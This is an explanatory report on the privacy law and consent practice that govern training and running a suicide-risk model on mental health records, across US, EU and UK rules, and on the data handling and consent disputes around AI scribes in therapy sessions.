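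Once a patient has signed, the provider can largely handle the records under HIPAA's rules and doesn't have to store them separately. But it still has to know who has signed, and Mintz lists tracking consents and processing revocations among the procedures providers must update. For the suicide model, this means adding a consent field to the training data and removing the programme's records for anyone who signed only an older, narrower form.

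A programme may also release identifiable records to researchers without individual consent if the project has a valid waiver under HIPAA or meets the equivalent conditions in the rules on human subjects. Part 2 has no matching exception for general quality improvement. It does allow audits and evaluations without consent, but building a suicide model for the whole provider is unlikely to count as evaluating the substance use programme. Classifying a model as research can therefore let a team use Part 2 records that it couldn't use if the same model were classified as quality improvement. This gives teams a reason to prefer the research label, but the project's design still has to justify it.

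The 2024 amendments also created a category called substance use disorder counselling notes, defined much like psychotherapy notes. The single consent doesn't cover these notes, so patients must consent to their use separately, and a programme can't make treatment depend on that consent.

#### Limits on use in legal proceedings

Nobody may use Part 2 records, or testimony about them, in civil, criminal, administrative or legislative proceedings against the patient without the patient's specific consent or a court order. This restriction also applies to vendors that obtain the records, and the single consent doesn't lift it. By comparison, HIPAA allows a provider to respond to some subpoenas without a court order.

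The restriction could affect the use of a suicide-risk model. If a patient's methadone history raises her score and a clinician cites that score at a hearing on whether to detain her, the clinician is putting Part 2 information before a court. Before showing scores to clinicians, the provider should get a lawyer's advice on whether such a hearing counts as a proceeding against the patient.

#### Enforcement since February 2026

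Compliance with the amended rule became mandatory on 16 February 2026. On the same day, the Office for Civil Rights at HHS began accepting complaints and breach reports about these records. According to HHS, civil enforcement had not been available for them before. The office can negotiate settlements, require corrective action or impose fines, with penalties in line with HIPAA's.

It is uncertain how strictly the office will use these powers. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, observed in February 2026 that HHS had so far done little to enforce Part 2, and found it unclear whether the office would combine investigations involving both HIPAA and Part 2. One new right, to a list of disclosures, has no compliance date yet because HHS has tied it to a future change in HIPAA.

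### Stricter state law

Meeting both federal rules may not be enough, because state law can require written consent where HIPAA doesn't, and Part 2 expressly leaves stricter state prohibitions in place. In Illinois, for example, the Mental Health and Developmental Disabilities Confidentiality Act protects records and communications from mental health services generally, so ordinary progress notes can have more protection there than under HIPAA.

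A provider with clinics in several states should therefore add a column for state law to its list. If it can't separate patients by state, it will have to apply the strictest rule to everyone.

### The European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since May 2018, puts all health data in a special category. To use such data, an organisation needs both a lawful basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9.

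For live scoring, a public hospital would usually rely on its public task under Article 6 and on the Article 9 exception for providing or managing health care. A private provider might use legitimate interests as its lawful basis instead. Research has its own exception, which requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards such as replacing names with codes. Training a model for the provider's own use could fall under the health care exception or the research one, depending on its purpose.

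Explicit consent is another option, but often a poor one. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given and patients must be able to withdraw it, but someone on a locked ward may doubt that refusing is safe.

Countries can add their own conditions for health data, so a permission that works in the Netherlands may not work in Germany. Large-scale use of health data also requires a written risk assessment beforehand.

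Live scores also raise a problem under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in SCHUFA, a case about credit scores, that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. A suicide risk score that clinicians follow almost automatically could fall under the same rule, even if a clinician formally makes the decision.

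#### Permits under the European Health Data Space

The EU regulation on the European Health Data Space came into force on 26 March 2025, but a provider can't yet rely on its rules on secondary use. Most of them apply from 26 March 2029, and those for some types of data, including genetic data, from 2031.

Under the new system, an organisation that wants other providers' data will apply to a national health data access body for a permit. Permitted purposes include training and testing algorithms. Successful applicants will work on the data in a secure computing environment and may take out only anonymous results. They can't use the data to make decisions that harm individuals, to set insurance terms or to advertise. Patients will be able to opt out, with some exceptions.

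If the hypothetical provider were in the EU, it could use a permit to train its model on a larger population. It would not need one to use its own records, which would stay under the GDPR. A permit wouldn't authorise live scoring, because that requires identifying the patient. As a holder of health records, the provider would have to supply data when other applicants got permits.

### The United Kingdom

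The UK has its own version of the GDPR, with the same two-part structure. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended it, in part by adding a definition of scientific research that covers commercial work.

Health services must also respect the common law duty of confidentiality, which is separate from data protection law. A clinician who receives information in confidence may share it with the team caring for the patient, because the patient's consent is implied. For most other purposes, the provider needs explicit consent, a legal power or requirement to disclose, or an overriding public interest. A project that relies on a lawful basis other than consent under the GDPR may therefore still need consent under the duty of confidentiality.

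In England and Wales, section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 and regulations from 2002 allow the use of confidential patient information for medical purposes where getting consent or using anonymous data isn't practicable. The Health Research Authority decides on research applications and the health secretary decides on others, with advice from the independent Confidentiality Advisory Group. Approval lifts only the duty of confidentiality, so the project must still comply with data protection law.

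The exemption suits training better than live scoring, because it isn't meant for deciding how to treat particular individuals. The patient's own team can rely on implied consent for live scoring if patients would reasonably expect it.

Implied consent doesn't cover developing or testing software. The Royal Free hospital trust in London gave the AI company DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app for detecting kidney injury. In 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office ruled that the trust had broken data protection law, partly because patients would not have expected this use of their records.

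### One patient's file

Suppose one of the hypothetical provider's 50,000 patients has depression. She sees a therapist every week and gets methadone from the provider's substance use programme. Her file contains a diagnosis, progress notes, separate psychotherapy notes, methadone records and the scribe vendor's transcript of a therapy session.

The table applies if she lives in a US state with no stricter law, Part 2 covers only the substance use programme, and the model counts as quality improvement for the provider's own use.

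| Item | Training the model | Live scoring | Sharing with a vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression diagnosis | Allowed as operations | Allowed as treatment | Allowed under a business associate contract |
| Progress notes | Allowed as operations, after a check for copied text | Allowed as treatment, after the same check | Allowed under the same contract |
| Psychotherapy notes | Exclude unless she signs a specific authorisation | Exclude unless she signs one | Exclude unless the authorisation covers the vendor |
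| Methadone records | Allowed if she has signed the single consent | Allowed if she has signed it | Allowed with the consent and a contract |
| Session transcript | Depends on where the provider keeps it | Depends on where the provider keeps it | Contract needed to make it; further use depends on its status |

The definition of psychotherapy notes expressly excludes the diagnosis, so the special rules for those notes do not apply to it. If the clinic sends the diagnosis to the substance use programme, only the programme's copy becomes a Part 2 record. The data team should therefore take the diagnosis from the clinic's system.

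A patient's therapist can keep using the psychotherapy notes to treat her. The therapist could read them, decide that she is at risk and act on that, but can't feed them into a machine learning model without her authorisation.

If she hasn't signed the single consent, the provider has to remove the programme's records from both the training data and the information used to score her. Part 2 allows disclosure to medical staff in a genuine emergency when they can't get consent, but routinely scoring every patient is not an emergency. Some information about her addiction may still remain in the file, because her psychiatrist can write down what she says about her methadone, and doing so does not in itself make the note a Part 2 record.

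Under a separate arrangement in Part 2, a substance use programme can share records with a vendor without patient consent if the vendor agrees in writing to follow the rule and, if necessary, to resist demands for the records in court. The programme can share only what the vendor needs to provide its service to the programme. The arrangement would cover a company that processes the programme's data, but probably not one that uses the data to build a model for the rest of the provider.

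The transcript is the hardest item to classify. If the provider files it in the main record, it isn't a psychotherapy note, even though it contains every word she said. If the provider stores it separately, it looks more like one, but the definition covers notes recorded by a mental health professional, and the vendor's software produced this text. The cautious course is to treat a separate transcript as a psychotherapy note and keep it out of the model. A transcript of a counselling session in the methadone programme would also be a Part 2 record. Other laws, including those on wiretapping, determine whether the provider may record her at all.

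These distinctions would largely not apply to a patient in England. All five items are special-category data and confidential, and psychotherapy notes have no separate legal class. The provider would have to base its decision to exclude those notes on necessity and the patient's expectations.

### When protected text turns up in an ordinary note

The table works only if each document contains what its label suggests, but clinicians copy text from one document to another. Suppose the therapist is about to go on leave and pastes two paragraphs from the psychotherapy notes into a progress note, so that a colleague will know that a relative abused the patient. Another clinician pastes in a dosing summary from the methadone programme. The provider's list marks progress notes as "allowed as operations", so the software collects both passages for training.

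The law treats the two passages differently. Under HHS guidance, psychotherapy notes don't include anything kept in the medical record, so the pasted paragraphs probably lose their special protection under HIPAA. The provider may then be allowed to train a model on them, although the patient never agreed and the therapist may have broken the rules by sharing them. The dosing summary generally keeps its Part 2 status after the programme sends it elsewhere. If the patient hasn't signed the single consent, training on the summary could violate Part 2.

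A provider should therefore search its progress notes before training. To find Part 2 material, it can look for the names of the programme and its staff, the programme's templates, and phrases about methadone doses. Pasted therapy content is harder to find. Software could compare progress notes with psychotherapy notes for matching passages, but that would be a use of the psychotherapy notes and, on a literal reading, would need authorisation. It is safer to ask therapists which notes they have pasted material into, and to search only the progress notes for long passages that read like an account of a session.

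Checking a sample gives some idea of what the search missed. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen progress notes and find no protected text, up to about 1% of all the notes could still contain some, at the 95% confidence level, or up to about 5,000 notes in an archive of 500,000.

When reviewers find a protected passage, the data team should remove it from the training set and tell the provider's privacy officer, who must decide whether the copying was a reportable breach. If the provider has used or disclosed information unlawfully, HIPAA puts the burden on the provider to show that it gave the required notifications or that no breach occurred. The provider should also find out why staff were copying protected text. If therapists have no other way to brief a colleague before going on leave, they will keep doing it, and the next training set will contain protected passages too.

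## Choosing how to ask or inform patients

A provider with a legal right to use records still has to decide what to tell patients and whether to let them refuse. It should treat training a model on old records and using a model to score a current patient as separate questions, because someone may accept one and object to the other. Recording a therapy session is a third question, since a patient's answers to the first two don't show whether they would agree to be recorded.

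### Five ways to ask or inform

With specific consent, each patient agrees to one named project. With broad consent, the patient agrees once to a range of future projects. Dynamic consent gives patients an online account where they can make and change their choices. Under an opt-out, the provider uses the record unless the patient objects. With notice alone, the provider tells patients how it uses their records but offers no choice.

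| Form | What patients learn | Cost to run | What withdrawal achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | The purpose, data and risks of one project | High, because staff must reach every patient for every project | Keeps the record out of that project's later work |
| Broad consent | The kinds of project covered and who approves them | Moderate: one conversation and a register of answers | Keeps the record out of all later projects |
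| Dynamic consent | Each new project or type of data as it comes up | High at first, for secure accounts and help with using them | Can stop one use and leave others in place |
| Opt-out | What the provider does with records and how to refuse | Low to moderate: publicity, a way to refuse, and a check before each data extract | Keeps the record out of later extracts |
| Notice alone | What the provider does with records | Low | Nothing, unless the law gives a separate right to object |

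Specific consent gives the best evidence that a patient agreed to a particular use, but it is slow, and a provider must ask again for each new project. If the hypothetical provider spent ten minutes on each of its 50,000 patients, it would need about 8,300 staff hours per project, or roughly five people working full time for a year.

Broad consent avoids repeated requests, but a patient who agrees to "research that improves care" may not imagine software whose alerts could lead to her own detention. A provider can reduce this problem by listing the uses that the consent doesn't cover. In the EU, the GDPR also requires consent to be specific, which limits how vague the wording can be.

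Dynamic consent gives patients the most control. In *Ethical dilemmas posed by mobile health and machine learning in psychiatry research*, Jacobson, Bentley and colleagues (2020) suggest letting people choose by type of data, so someone could share a daily diary but not their location. They warn that this can make predictions less accurate, because some algorithms need several types of data together. In a records project, many patients might share their diagnoses but withhold their notes. The provider also needs a default for people who never log in, who may include those with the most severe depression. For them, dynamic consent works as an opt-out if the default is to use their data, and as an opt-in if it is not.

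An opt-out keeps most records in the dataset and still lets people refuse, though patients who do not respond may agree, may not care, or may never have opened the letter. Informing patients without letting them refuse suits reviews that missing records would make worthless, such as a count of how often each ward uses restraint. But a patient who objects can then protect herself only by telling clinicians less or leaving care.

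The choice between opt-in and opt-out consent has a large effect on how many people take part. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies of consent to the reuse of health records. Across 13 studies that required people to opt in, 84% agreed overall, though the rate in individual studies ranged from 18.6% to 99%. In the one study that used only an opt-out, 96.8% stayed in. The 84% figure depends heavily on one telephone survey about vaccination, which supplied nearly half the opt-in sample.

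The fairest comparison of opt-in and opt-out consent comes from an Australian trial in which researchers wanted to link children's vaccination and hospital records. They randomly assigned about 1,100 mothers to one procedure or the other. Only 21% of the opt-in group opted in, while 95.6% of the opt-out group didn't opt out. Most of these mothers can't have held strong views either way, since the outcome depended on the default.

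Consent rates also depend on how staff ask. Among the opt-in studies, 90.3% of people agreed when the question was part of registration or intake, 85.5% when someone asked aloud, and 56.5% when the request came by post. The rate was 90.1% for broad consent and 79.2% for specific consent, but these figures come from different studies of different patients. A provider that gets back half of the consent forms it posts can't conclude that the other half of its patients object.

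### What makes consent valid

Jacobson and colleagues list five elements of informed consent. The researcher must disclose the risks and benefits, and the participant must understand the study, be competent to decide, decide freely, and accept or decline.

Adedeji, Farayola and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health*, turn part of this into a rule that software can check. Their case study is a system that looks for signs of mental illness in people's spending. In slightly simplified notation, the rule is:

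Valid(p, t) → Capacity(p) ∧ Informed(p) ∧ Voluntary(p)

A person's consent is valid at a given time only if they have the capacity to decide, have adequate information and are acting voluntarily. Meeting all three conditions doesn't guarantee that the consent is valid.

The formula attaches a time to consent but not to capacity, even though a psychiatric patient's capacity can come and go. A patient may agree to everything during a manic episode and be appalled a month later. A diagnosis alone doesn't show that someone lacks capacity, and Adedeji and colleagues accept that judging it may take a clinician. Staff should therefore ask for consent when the patient is well, record the date and ask again later. Jacobson and colleagues likewise recommend returning to the terms throughout a study. The provider should also explain at the start what will happen to the data if the patient becomes too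 ill to withdraw consent.

Detention makes it hard to know whether a patient's consent is voluntary, because the staff who would note a refusal also decide about leave and discharge. In the Toronto interviews described below, a former inpatient complained that staff charted everything she said and did, and that old entries came up years later at hearings and review boards. It would be safer to have someone outside the ward team ask, to keep the answer from the treating clinicians, or to wait until after discharge.

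Outpatients can feel a milder version of the same pressure. A patient who has waited months for a therapist may not want to disappoint the therapist by refusing. The therapist can hand over the leaflet, but someone else should collect the patient's answer.

A parent may sign for a minor who has more at stake in the decision. A teenager's file can contain things she has hidden from her parents, or allegations about them, and a letter home asking for permission could reveal that she is in treatment. US research rules generally require a parent's permission and the child's own agreement, unless a committee waives them. If state law lets a minor get addiction treatment without a parent's consent, Part 2 allows only the minor to consent to disclosure. In a Dutch study of young people in residential care, which de Man and colleagues include in their review, those under 16 needed a parent's consent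 as well as their own. About 66% of the young people in the study had consent on file. A provider should ask again when a patient becomes an adult, since the patient may not agree with the parent's earlier answer.

The high agreement rates at intake are least reassuring when patients are in crisis. Many psychiatric patients are admitted on one of the worst days of their lives, and they may sign anything they think they must sign to get a bed. The provider could give them a short notice on admission and ask for consent at a later outpatient visit. Fewer patients would probably sign, but the provider could be more confident that those who did meant to agree.

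Switching to an opt-out doesn't avoid these problems, because a patient who is too ill to understand the notice or too frightened to object can't use it.

### Why withdrawal doesn't undo training

Leaving a withdrawn patient's record out of the next training run doesn't change a model that the provider has already trained.

A model can still reflect a patient's record after she withdraws. Suppose a very simple model predicts risk from past frequencies. Of 20 patients who had a previous suicide attempt and a recent discharge, two made another attempt, so the model gives similar patients a risk of 10%. One of those two then withdraws. Without her record, the figure would be 1 in 19, or about 5%, but the model will keep using 10% until someone recalculates it.

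Larger models are harder to correct. Training adjusts thousands or billions of numbers, called parameters, in response to many records. Each record's influence is spread across these parameters, so an engineer can't find one patient's contribution and delete it. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without that patient's record. Researchers are developing "machine unlearning", which adjusts an existing model to resemble one that was never trained on the record, but it is hard to check that the record's influence is gone.

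Adedeji and colleagues propose that once a person withdraws consent, it is invalid from then on and the system must stop using their data. As with a revoked HIPAA authorisation, it is unclear whether this rules out running a model that has already been trained on the data. One patient usually has a tiny effect on a model trained on 50,000 records, which supports letting it run unless it has memorised details about that patient.

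Retraining a suicide risk model built on coded histories takes fairly little computing. If the provider does this every six months, it can promise that a withdrawn record will stop affecting the live model within about six months. To keep that promise, it needs a list of whose records went into each version. It can't easily make the same promise about a large language model that a vendor trained on patients' notes. Patients should know the difference before they agree, so if the leaflet says "you can withdraw your data at any time", it should also explain what happens to the model.

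### What mental health patients say they want

*Perceptions and preferences about granular data sharing and privacy* (Soni et al., 2019) reports questionnaire responses from 86 behavioural health patients, of whom 37 were Latino and 32 had a serious mental illness. Most (82.5%) considered mental health information sensitive, yet 96.5% were at least somewhat willing to share their data for research with their care facilities and universities. Patients generally wanted to share information less widely among their own providers when they considered it more sensitive. These findings support letting patients choose which types of data to share and with whom, which researchers call granular control.

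Shen, Sequeira and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Privacy Perspectives on Health Information Exchange in a Mental Health Context*, interviewed 14 patients at a Toronto hospital for mental health and addiction. All were willing to have their records exchanged electronically for care, and to have de-identified or aggregated data used for planning and approved research. They knew little about their legal rights and rarely mentioned consent. News of hacking didn't trouble them much, because they thought breaches were inevitable. They worried more about what they had seen themselves, such as staff discussing patients in waiting areas. One man's insurer had sent his entire medical record to the president of his company, who then tried to force him out.

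Shen and colleagues struggled to recruit distrustful people, and all but one of the 14 people they interviewed were generally trusting of others. The interviews help explain why patients trust a service, but they can't show how many do.

Many young people want the right to refuse to share their mental health data. Dekel, Marchant and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Young People*, analysed survey responses from 1,765 people in the UK aged 16 to 24, of whom 82% had harmed themselves. About 77% strongly agreed that they should be able to opt out of sharing mental health data, while 68% strongly agreed that such data should be used to understand mental illness. About 11% strongly agreed that they would be less likely to use mental health services if they knew researchers would get their data. If even some of them acted on this, a sharing scheme could keep people out of care. The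 answers date from 2019 and 2020, and most respondents found the survey through social media, so the percentages may not hold for patients in general.

*Patient trust in the use of machine learning based clinical decision support* (Perfalk et al., 2024) surveyed psychiatric patients in Denmark about machine learning in their own treatment. Of the 6,000 people invited, 992 completed the survey. Before answering, one group saw four slides on how machine learning software works, another saw four slides on ordinary clinical decisions, and a third saw no slides.

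Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 0 to 10. The median for wanting to be able to opt out was 7 among those who saw no slides, 6 after the slides on ordinary decisions and 5 after the slides on machine learning. The machine learning slides also raised overall trust by about 4 or 5%. In all three groups, the median was 10 for the importance of getting an explanation for a model's recommendation and 8 for the worry that errors in their records would lead to wrong recommendations.

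The effect on trust was small, and the researchers measured it straight after the slides. The effect was weaker or absent in men and in people with psychotic disorders. The survey also left out people receiving coercive treatment, who perhaps have the strongest reasons to distrust the software.

These studies suggest that most patients who answer surveys will support the use of their records if they know about it and can refuse. But the samples include few people who avoid services or researchers.

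### How the CRIS register works

The Clinical Record Interactive Search (CRIS) is a research register at South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust, which provides mental health care for an area of about 1.3 million residents. It opened in 2008, after patients led the design of its security model. *Using routine clinical and administrative data to produce a dataset of attendances*, which used the register, counted 231,688 patients in April 2014. By 2026 the trust had records for over 500,000 patients, according to *Smoking and obsessive–compulsive symptoms in patients with schizophrenia*.

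Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025) give the fullest recent account in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*. Some of them work for the trust or for a company with a similar platform, so they have a stake in the issue.

The register starts with a copy of the trust's EHR. Software removes names and other identifiers from the coded fields and the free text. It takes each patient's name from the EHR and searches that patient's notes for matches. Ford and colleagues report 98% recall, meaning that the software misses two of every 100 identifiers in the text, and 98% precision, meaning that two of every 100 items it removes are not identifiers.

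Because some identifiers remain, CRIS has other safeguards. *Developing a new model for patient recruitment in mental health services* explains that each record gets a pseudonym, and researchers can't access the link between the pseudonym and the patient's number in the EHR. The data stay behind the trust's firewall, so researchers access them there and don't receive a copy. The system logs what researchers do, and misuse can lead to disciplinary action.

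Researchers need approval both for themselves and for their project. An oversight committee chaired by a patient reviews every application and reports to the trust's Caldicott Guardian, the senior person responsible for protecting patients' confidentiality. A team that wants to use patients' notes to develop language software must also state how much text it needs, why, who will have access and how long it will keep it. By 2025 researchers had built more than 100 such tools and published over 300 papers with CRIS data.

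Patients don't give specific consent. The trust publicises the register locally, and anyone with a record can ask to be taken out. *Ascertaining social worker contacts in routine mental healthcare and describing their distribution* cites this opt-out as one of the grounds for CRIS's approval under national data rules. Other groups of patients and carers advise on language software and on linking the data to other sources. The newest group had three training sessions first. This is close to the recommendations in *Patients as Agents in Behavioral Health Research and Service Provision* (2019), which include giving patients a say in plans for data analysis.

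CRIS is a good example to follow at the training stage. Its patient-led committee can reject a project that an individual patient would never have heard about, which makes up for some of the weakness of an opt-out. The opt-out depends on publicity, because patients can't use it unless they know about it. The trust could check by asking a sample of patients whether they know that CRIS exists. These arrangements don't work for live scoring, because clinicians need to know which patient each score belongs to.

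### Opt-outs in the NHS and the European Health Data Space

England also has a national data opt-out, which began in May 2018. It covers confidential patient information used for research and planning, and doesn't affect the patient's own care. It is a single choice, so a patient can't allow cancer research but refuse a model that predicts suicide risk. It generally doesn't apply to data that meet the official standard for anonymisation, to projects the patient has consented to, or to disclosures the law requires.

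If the hypothetical provider were in England and trained its model on identifiable records under section 251, it would normally have to leave out everyone who had used the national opt-out. A de-identified register may fall outside the national opt-out, which is why a local opt-out like the one at CRIS matters. Ford and colleagues describe Akrivia Health, a company that processes records for 20 mental health trusts in England and can apply both local and national opt-outs when it extracts the data.

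The European Health Data Space will create a similar right across the EU. *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (Misek, Bencze and colleagues, 2026) explains that people will be able to refuse secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and later change their minds. Each country will decide how to run its scheme and may offer finer choices than a single yes or no. This opt-out is separate from any national right to withhold records from other clinicians.

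The right to opt out has limits. Countries may make exceptions for certain purposes and for public bodies' research on matters of important public interest, according to the Council of the EU's summary of the 2024 deal on the law. Misek and colleagues note that an opt-out doesn't automatically apply across borders, so someone treated in two countries may have to opt out in both. In *Opt-out from secondary use under the EHDS Regulation* (2025), patient advocates writing for the biobank network BBMRI-ERIC call for countries to harmonise their systems.

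Under Article 71 of the regulation, an opt-out keeps a patient's records out of any permit that an access body issues afterwards, but projects with earlier permits can continue to use them. If a patient opts out after a company has received its permit, the company may still use their records to develop its model. The opt-out also does not cover a provider's use of its own records. For that, the patient would need to rely on the GDPR's separate right to object.

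### What refusals do to the data

Any form of choice creates gaps in the data, and these gaps are unlikely to be random. Suppose 10% of the hypothetical provider's 50,000 patients refuse, and over the next year 2% of these 5,000 people attempt suicide, compared with 1% of the other 45,000.

| Group | Patients | Attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 45,000 | 450 | 1.0% |
| Refused | 5,000 | 100 | 2.0% |
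| Everyone | 50,000 | 550 | 1.1% |

The dataset shows an attempt rate of 1.0%, when the true rate is 1.1%, because it leaves out the refusers, who are a tenth of the patients but account for 18% of the attempts. If the provider later scores everyone, including people who refused only to have their records used for training, the model may underestimate the refusers' average risk by about half.

The error grows with the number of refusals. If half the patients refused and still had twice the risk of the others, the rate in the dataset would be about 0.73%, a third too low. This is the main statistical argument for an opt-out, which usually produces far fewer refusals than an opt-in.

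Adjusting the model's scores upwards would fix the average if the provider knew the true rate. But refusers may also hide suicidal thoughts from their clinicians, so the warning signs in their records could differ from those in the training data, which the adjustment wouldn't fix.

Studies of real refusals give some support to the assumption that refusers are sicker. In the opt-in studies that de Man and colleagues reviewed, Dutch patients taking an epilepsy drug were about twice as likely to refuse if they also took antidepressants. In a New Zealand breast cancer register, 13% of women who hadn't consented had cancer that had spread, compared with 3% of those who had. But only seven studies in the review tested for such differences properly, and most were outside psychiatry, so they don't justify assuming that refusers in a mental health service have exactly twice the risk.

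The provider should still let people refuse. Refusals also show how far patients trust the service. In June 2021 more than a million people in England used the national opt-out, after the government announced a plan to collect family doctors' records centrally. They were reacting to the plan, not to any change in how sensitive their records were, and the government postponed it. Taking away the right to refuse would also give patients another reason to hide things from their clinicians.

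Some patients who refuse might agree under better terms. The provider could leave out free text, rule out commercial reuse, promise not to use scores as evidence in detention hearings, or give patients control of the committee that approves projects. The Danish experiment suggests that even a short explanation can help a little, though it measured attitudes, not actual refusals. The provider should also compare refusal rates across its clinics. If 4% of patients refuse at one clinic and 18% at another, managers should find out what has gone wrong at the second before trying to correct the statistics.

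## Recording therapy and psychiatric sessions with AI scribes

The hypothetical provider also plans to buy an ambient scribe, which usually sends a recording of the whole session to an outside company before anyone decides what belongs in the record.

Clinicians have good reasons to want an AI scribe. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that psychiatrists spend about three hours of each working day on documentation. It also cites a study of six US health systems in which the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. In the paper's own study, eight psychiatrists in Dubai held consultations with people trained to play patients, first typing their notes and then using a scribe. One simulated patient, playing someone with obsessive-compulsive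 disorder, said that when the psychiatrists weren't typing, they noticed sooner that the character was picking at clothes. Because the consultations with the scribe always came second, practice may explain some of the improvement.

### Where the recording goes

Most of the disputes described below involve a scribe made by the US company Abridge. Feldesman's *Health Care Providers Face Lawsuit Over Use of AI Note-Taking Platform*, a law firm article, describes how it works. A device with a microphone captures the conversation in the room and sends it to external servers, where software transcribes it. A model then drafts a note from the transcript, and the clinician edits and signs the note.

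| Stage | Who holds the data | For how long | What the patient needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | The device in the room, then the vendor | Days to months, depending on the contract | That the session is recorded, who gets the audio and when they delete it |
| Transcript | The vendor, and the provider if clinicians can open it | Sometimes longer than the audio | That a word-for-word text exists, and who can read it |
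| Draft note | The vendor's system or the EHR | Until the clinician signs or discards it | That software writes the first version |
| Clinician's edit | The EHR, and the vendor if it logs changes | Depends on the system | That the clinician checks the draft and can take things out |
| Signed record | The provider | Years, under state rules on medical records | Who can read it and how to ask for a correction |
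| Vendor's own copy | The vendor | Possibly indefinitely, once de-identified | Whether the company may use it to build products |

Storage limits vary widely. Kaiser Permanente, which uses Abridge in eight states and Washington, DC, keeps recordings for no more than 14 days, according to its statement in The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026). *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) quotes a New York doctor whose product team spoke of storage for up to a year, with staff studying the transcripts to improve the technology.

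Proof News' *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists* reports that the American Psychological Association advises storing such data for the minimum time necessary. A Kaiser social worker who likes the software told Proof News that she wanted the audio destroyed as soon as she finished her note, but a psychiatrist in Dubai worried that a glitch might erase a recording when no other notes existed. A provider can address both concerns by deleting the audio when the clinician signs the note, or after a few days if nobody signs it.

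A transcript records the whole therapy session, whereas a therapist might traditionally write a few sentences about a patient's progress, as a psychologist told Proof News. An earlier Proof News investigation found that a telehealth platform was using de-identified therapy sessions to train an AI model, and that one patient's transcripts had been exposed in court. Abridge's privacy policy also allows the company to develop products with de-identified conversations, though Kaiser says Abridge doesn't train its models on Kaiser patients' data. Patients need to know whether and how their own sessions can be used for these purposes.

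Patients may not be able to get the recording. The American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* describes one of the first US rulings on this, in which a Washington judge treated exam-room audio as administrative material, like handwritten notes. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?*, from September 2026, covers a patient's legal fight for the recording of a telehealth visit and suggests more such disputes may follow. Until the law is clearer, clinicians shouldn't promise patients a copy unless the provider has decided to give them one.

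### What a low refusal rate means

In a 2025 evaluation at Kaiser in California, cited by Lawrence and colleagues, fewer than 0.5% of patients refused an AI scribe when the clinic had a standard way of notifying them, such as a sign or a spoken explanation. The evaluation covered more than 2.5 million uses of a scribe. Lawrence and colleagues write "users", but the evaluation's title refers to uses, so the same patient may appear many times.

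Researchers at NYU Langone, a large academic health centre in New York, observed and interviewed 18 clinicians who were trying out an AI scribe, and surveyed 103 patients who said a doctor had used one during their visit. Given a brief description of the technology, 84 patients (81.6%) consented. When the description added details of the AI features, data storage and the companies involved, only 57 (55.3%) did. Nearly all (98.1%) said that knowing who had access to the recordings was important to their decision, and 59.2% did not want the vendor to have their data.

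About 250 of the hypothetical provider's 50,000 patients would refuse at Kaiser's rate, but more than 22,000 would if they responded like the New Yorkers who saw the full details. The true figure for well-informed patients is probably in between. People answering a survey give up nothing by refusing, whereas patients in a consulting room may trust the doctor and want the doctor's full attention. In the same survey, 74.8% said they were comfortable with their doctor using a scribe. The sample was small, English-speaking and highly educated, and none of the 18 clinicians was a psychiatrist.

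Even so, the Kaiser figure doesn't prove informed acceptance. A patient who walks past a sign without reading it counts as someone who didn't refuse. Some of the New York clinicians didn't use the scribe with patients who they had a "gut feeling" wouldn't like it, and patients who are never asked can't be counted as refusing. Refusing in person is also awkward. "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" one doctor asked the researchers.

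Some clinicians may not ask for permission to record. In the Dubai study, only two of the eight psychiatrists said they had asked. This is weak evidence about ordinary practice, because everyone knew the patients were acting. But it suggests that a provider can't rely on clinicians to remember to ask without a prompt.

A patient who agrees to be recorded may still hold back, and the refusal rate doesn't capture this. In the New York survey, 35.0% said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health if a scribe was recording, and 51.5% said the same about illegal activity. The provider could check whether its patients understood what they agreed to by asking 100 of them after their visits where the recording went and whether they could have said no. If most can't answer, a low refusal rate mainly reflects how poorly patients were informed.

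### The dispute at Kaiser

Kaiser's mental health staff say they don't have this information either. Several clinicians told The Markup in June 2026 that they have to get consent but that the process doesn't cover how long the company stores recordings, where it keeps them or who can access them. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker in Oakland who sits on the union's bargaining committee, said managers answered questions about safeguards with "empty assurances". Ligia Pacheco, a psychiatric social worker in Southern California, said a supervisor had told a colleague that it was unprofessional to share personal beliefs about AI at work.

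The staff also described pressure to use the tool. Marcucci-Morris, who represents colleagues in workplace investigations over late notes, said managers in these cases often recommend Abridge as a way to save time and avoid further discipline, which she considers coercive. She also objected to clinicians learning to tell patients that the scribe will reduce the doctor's burnout and allow more time with family, because patients may then feel guilty about refusing.

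Pacheco had also encountered the scribe as a Kaiser patient. Her doctor told her it would be used but didn't ask her permission. She refused, and the doctor stopped the recording but seemed uncomfortable afterwards. Pacheco later changed doctors.

Kaiser replied that clinicians must get consent before using Abridge and that nobody is recorded without knowing and agreeing. It said it meets HIPAA's requirements and doesn't use the data to train AI models. Its spokesperson told Proof News that the scribe is optional for staff and patients and that Kaiser keeps recordings for "a limited period", but didn't say how long. Kaiser told The Markup that the limit is 14 days.

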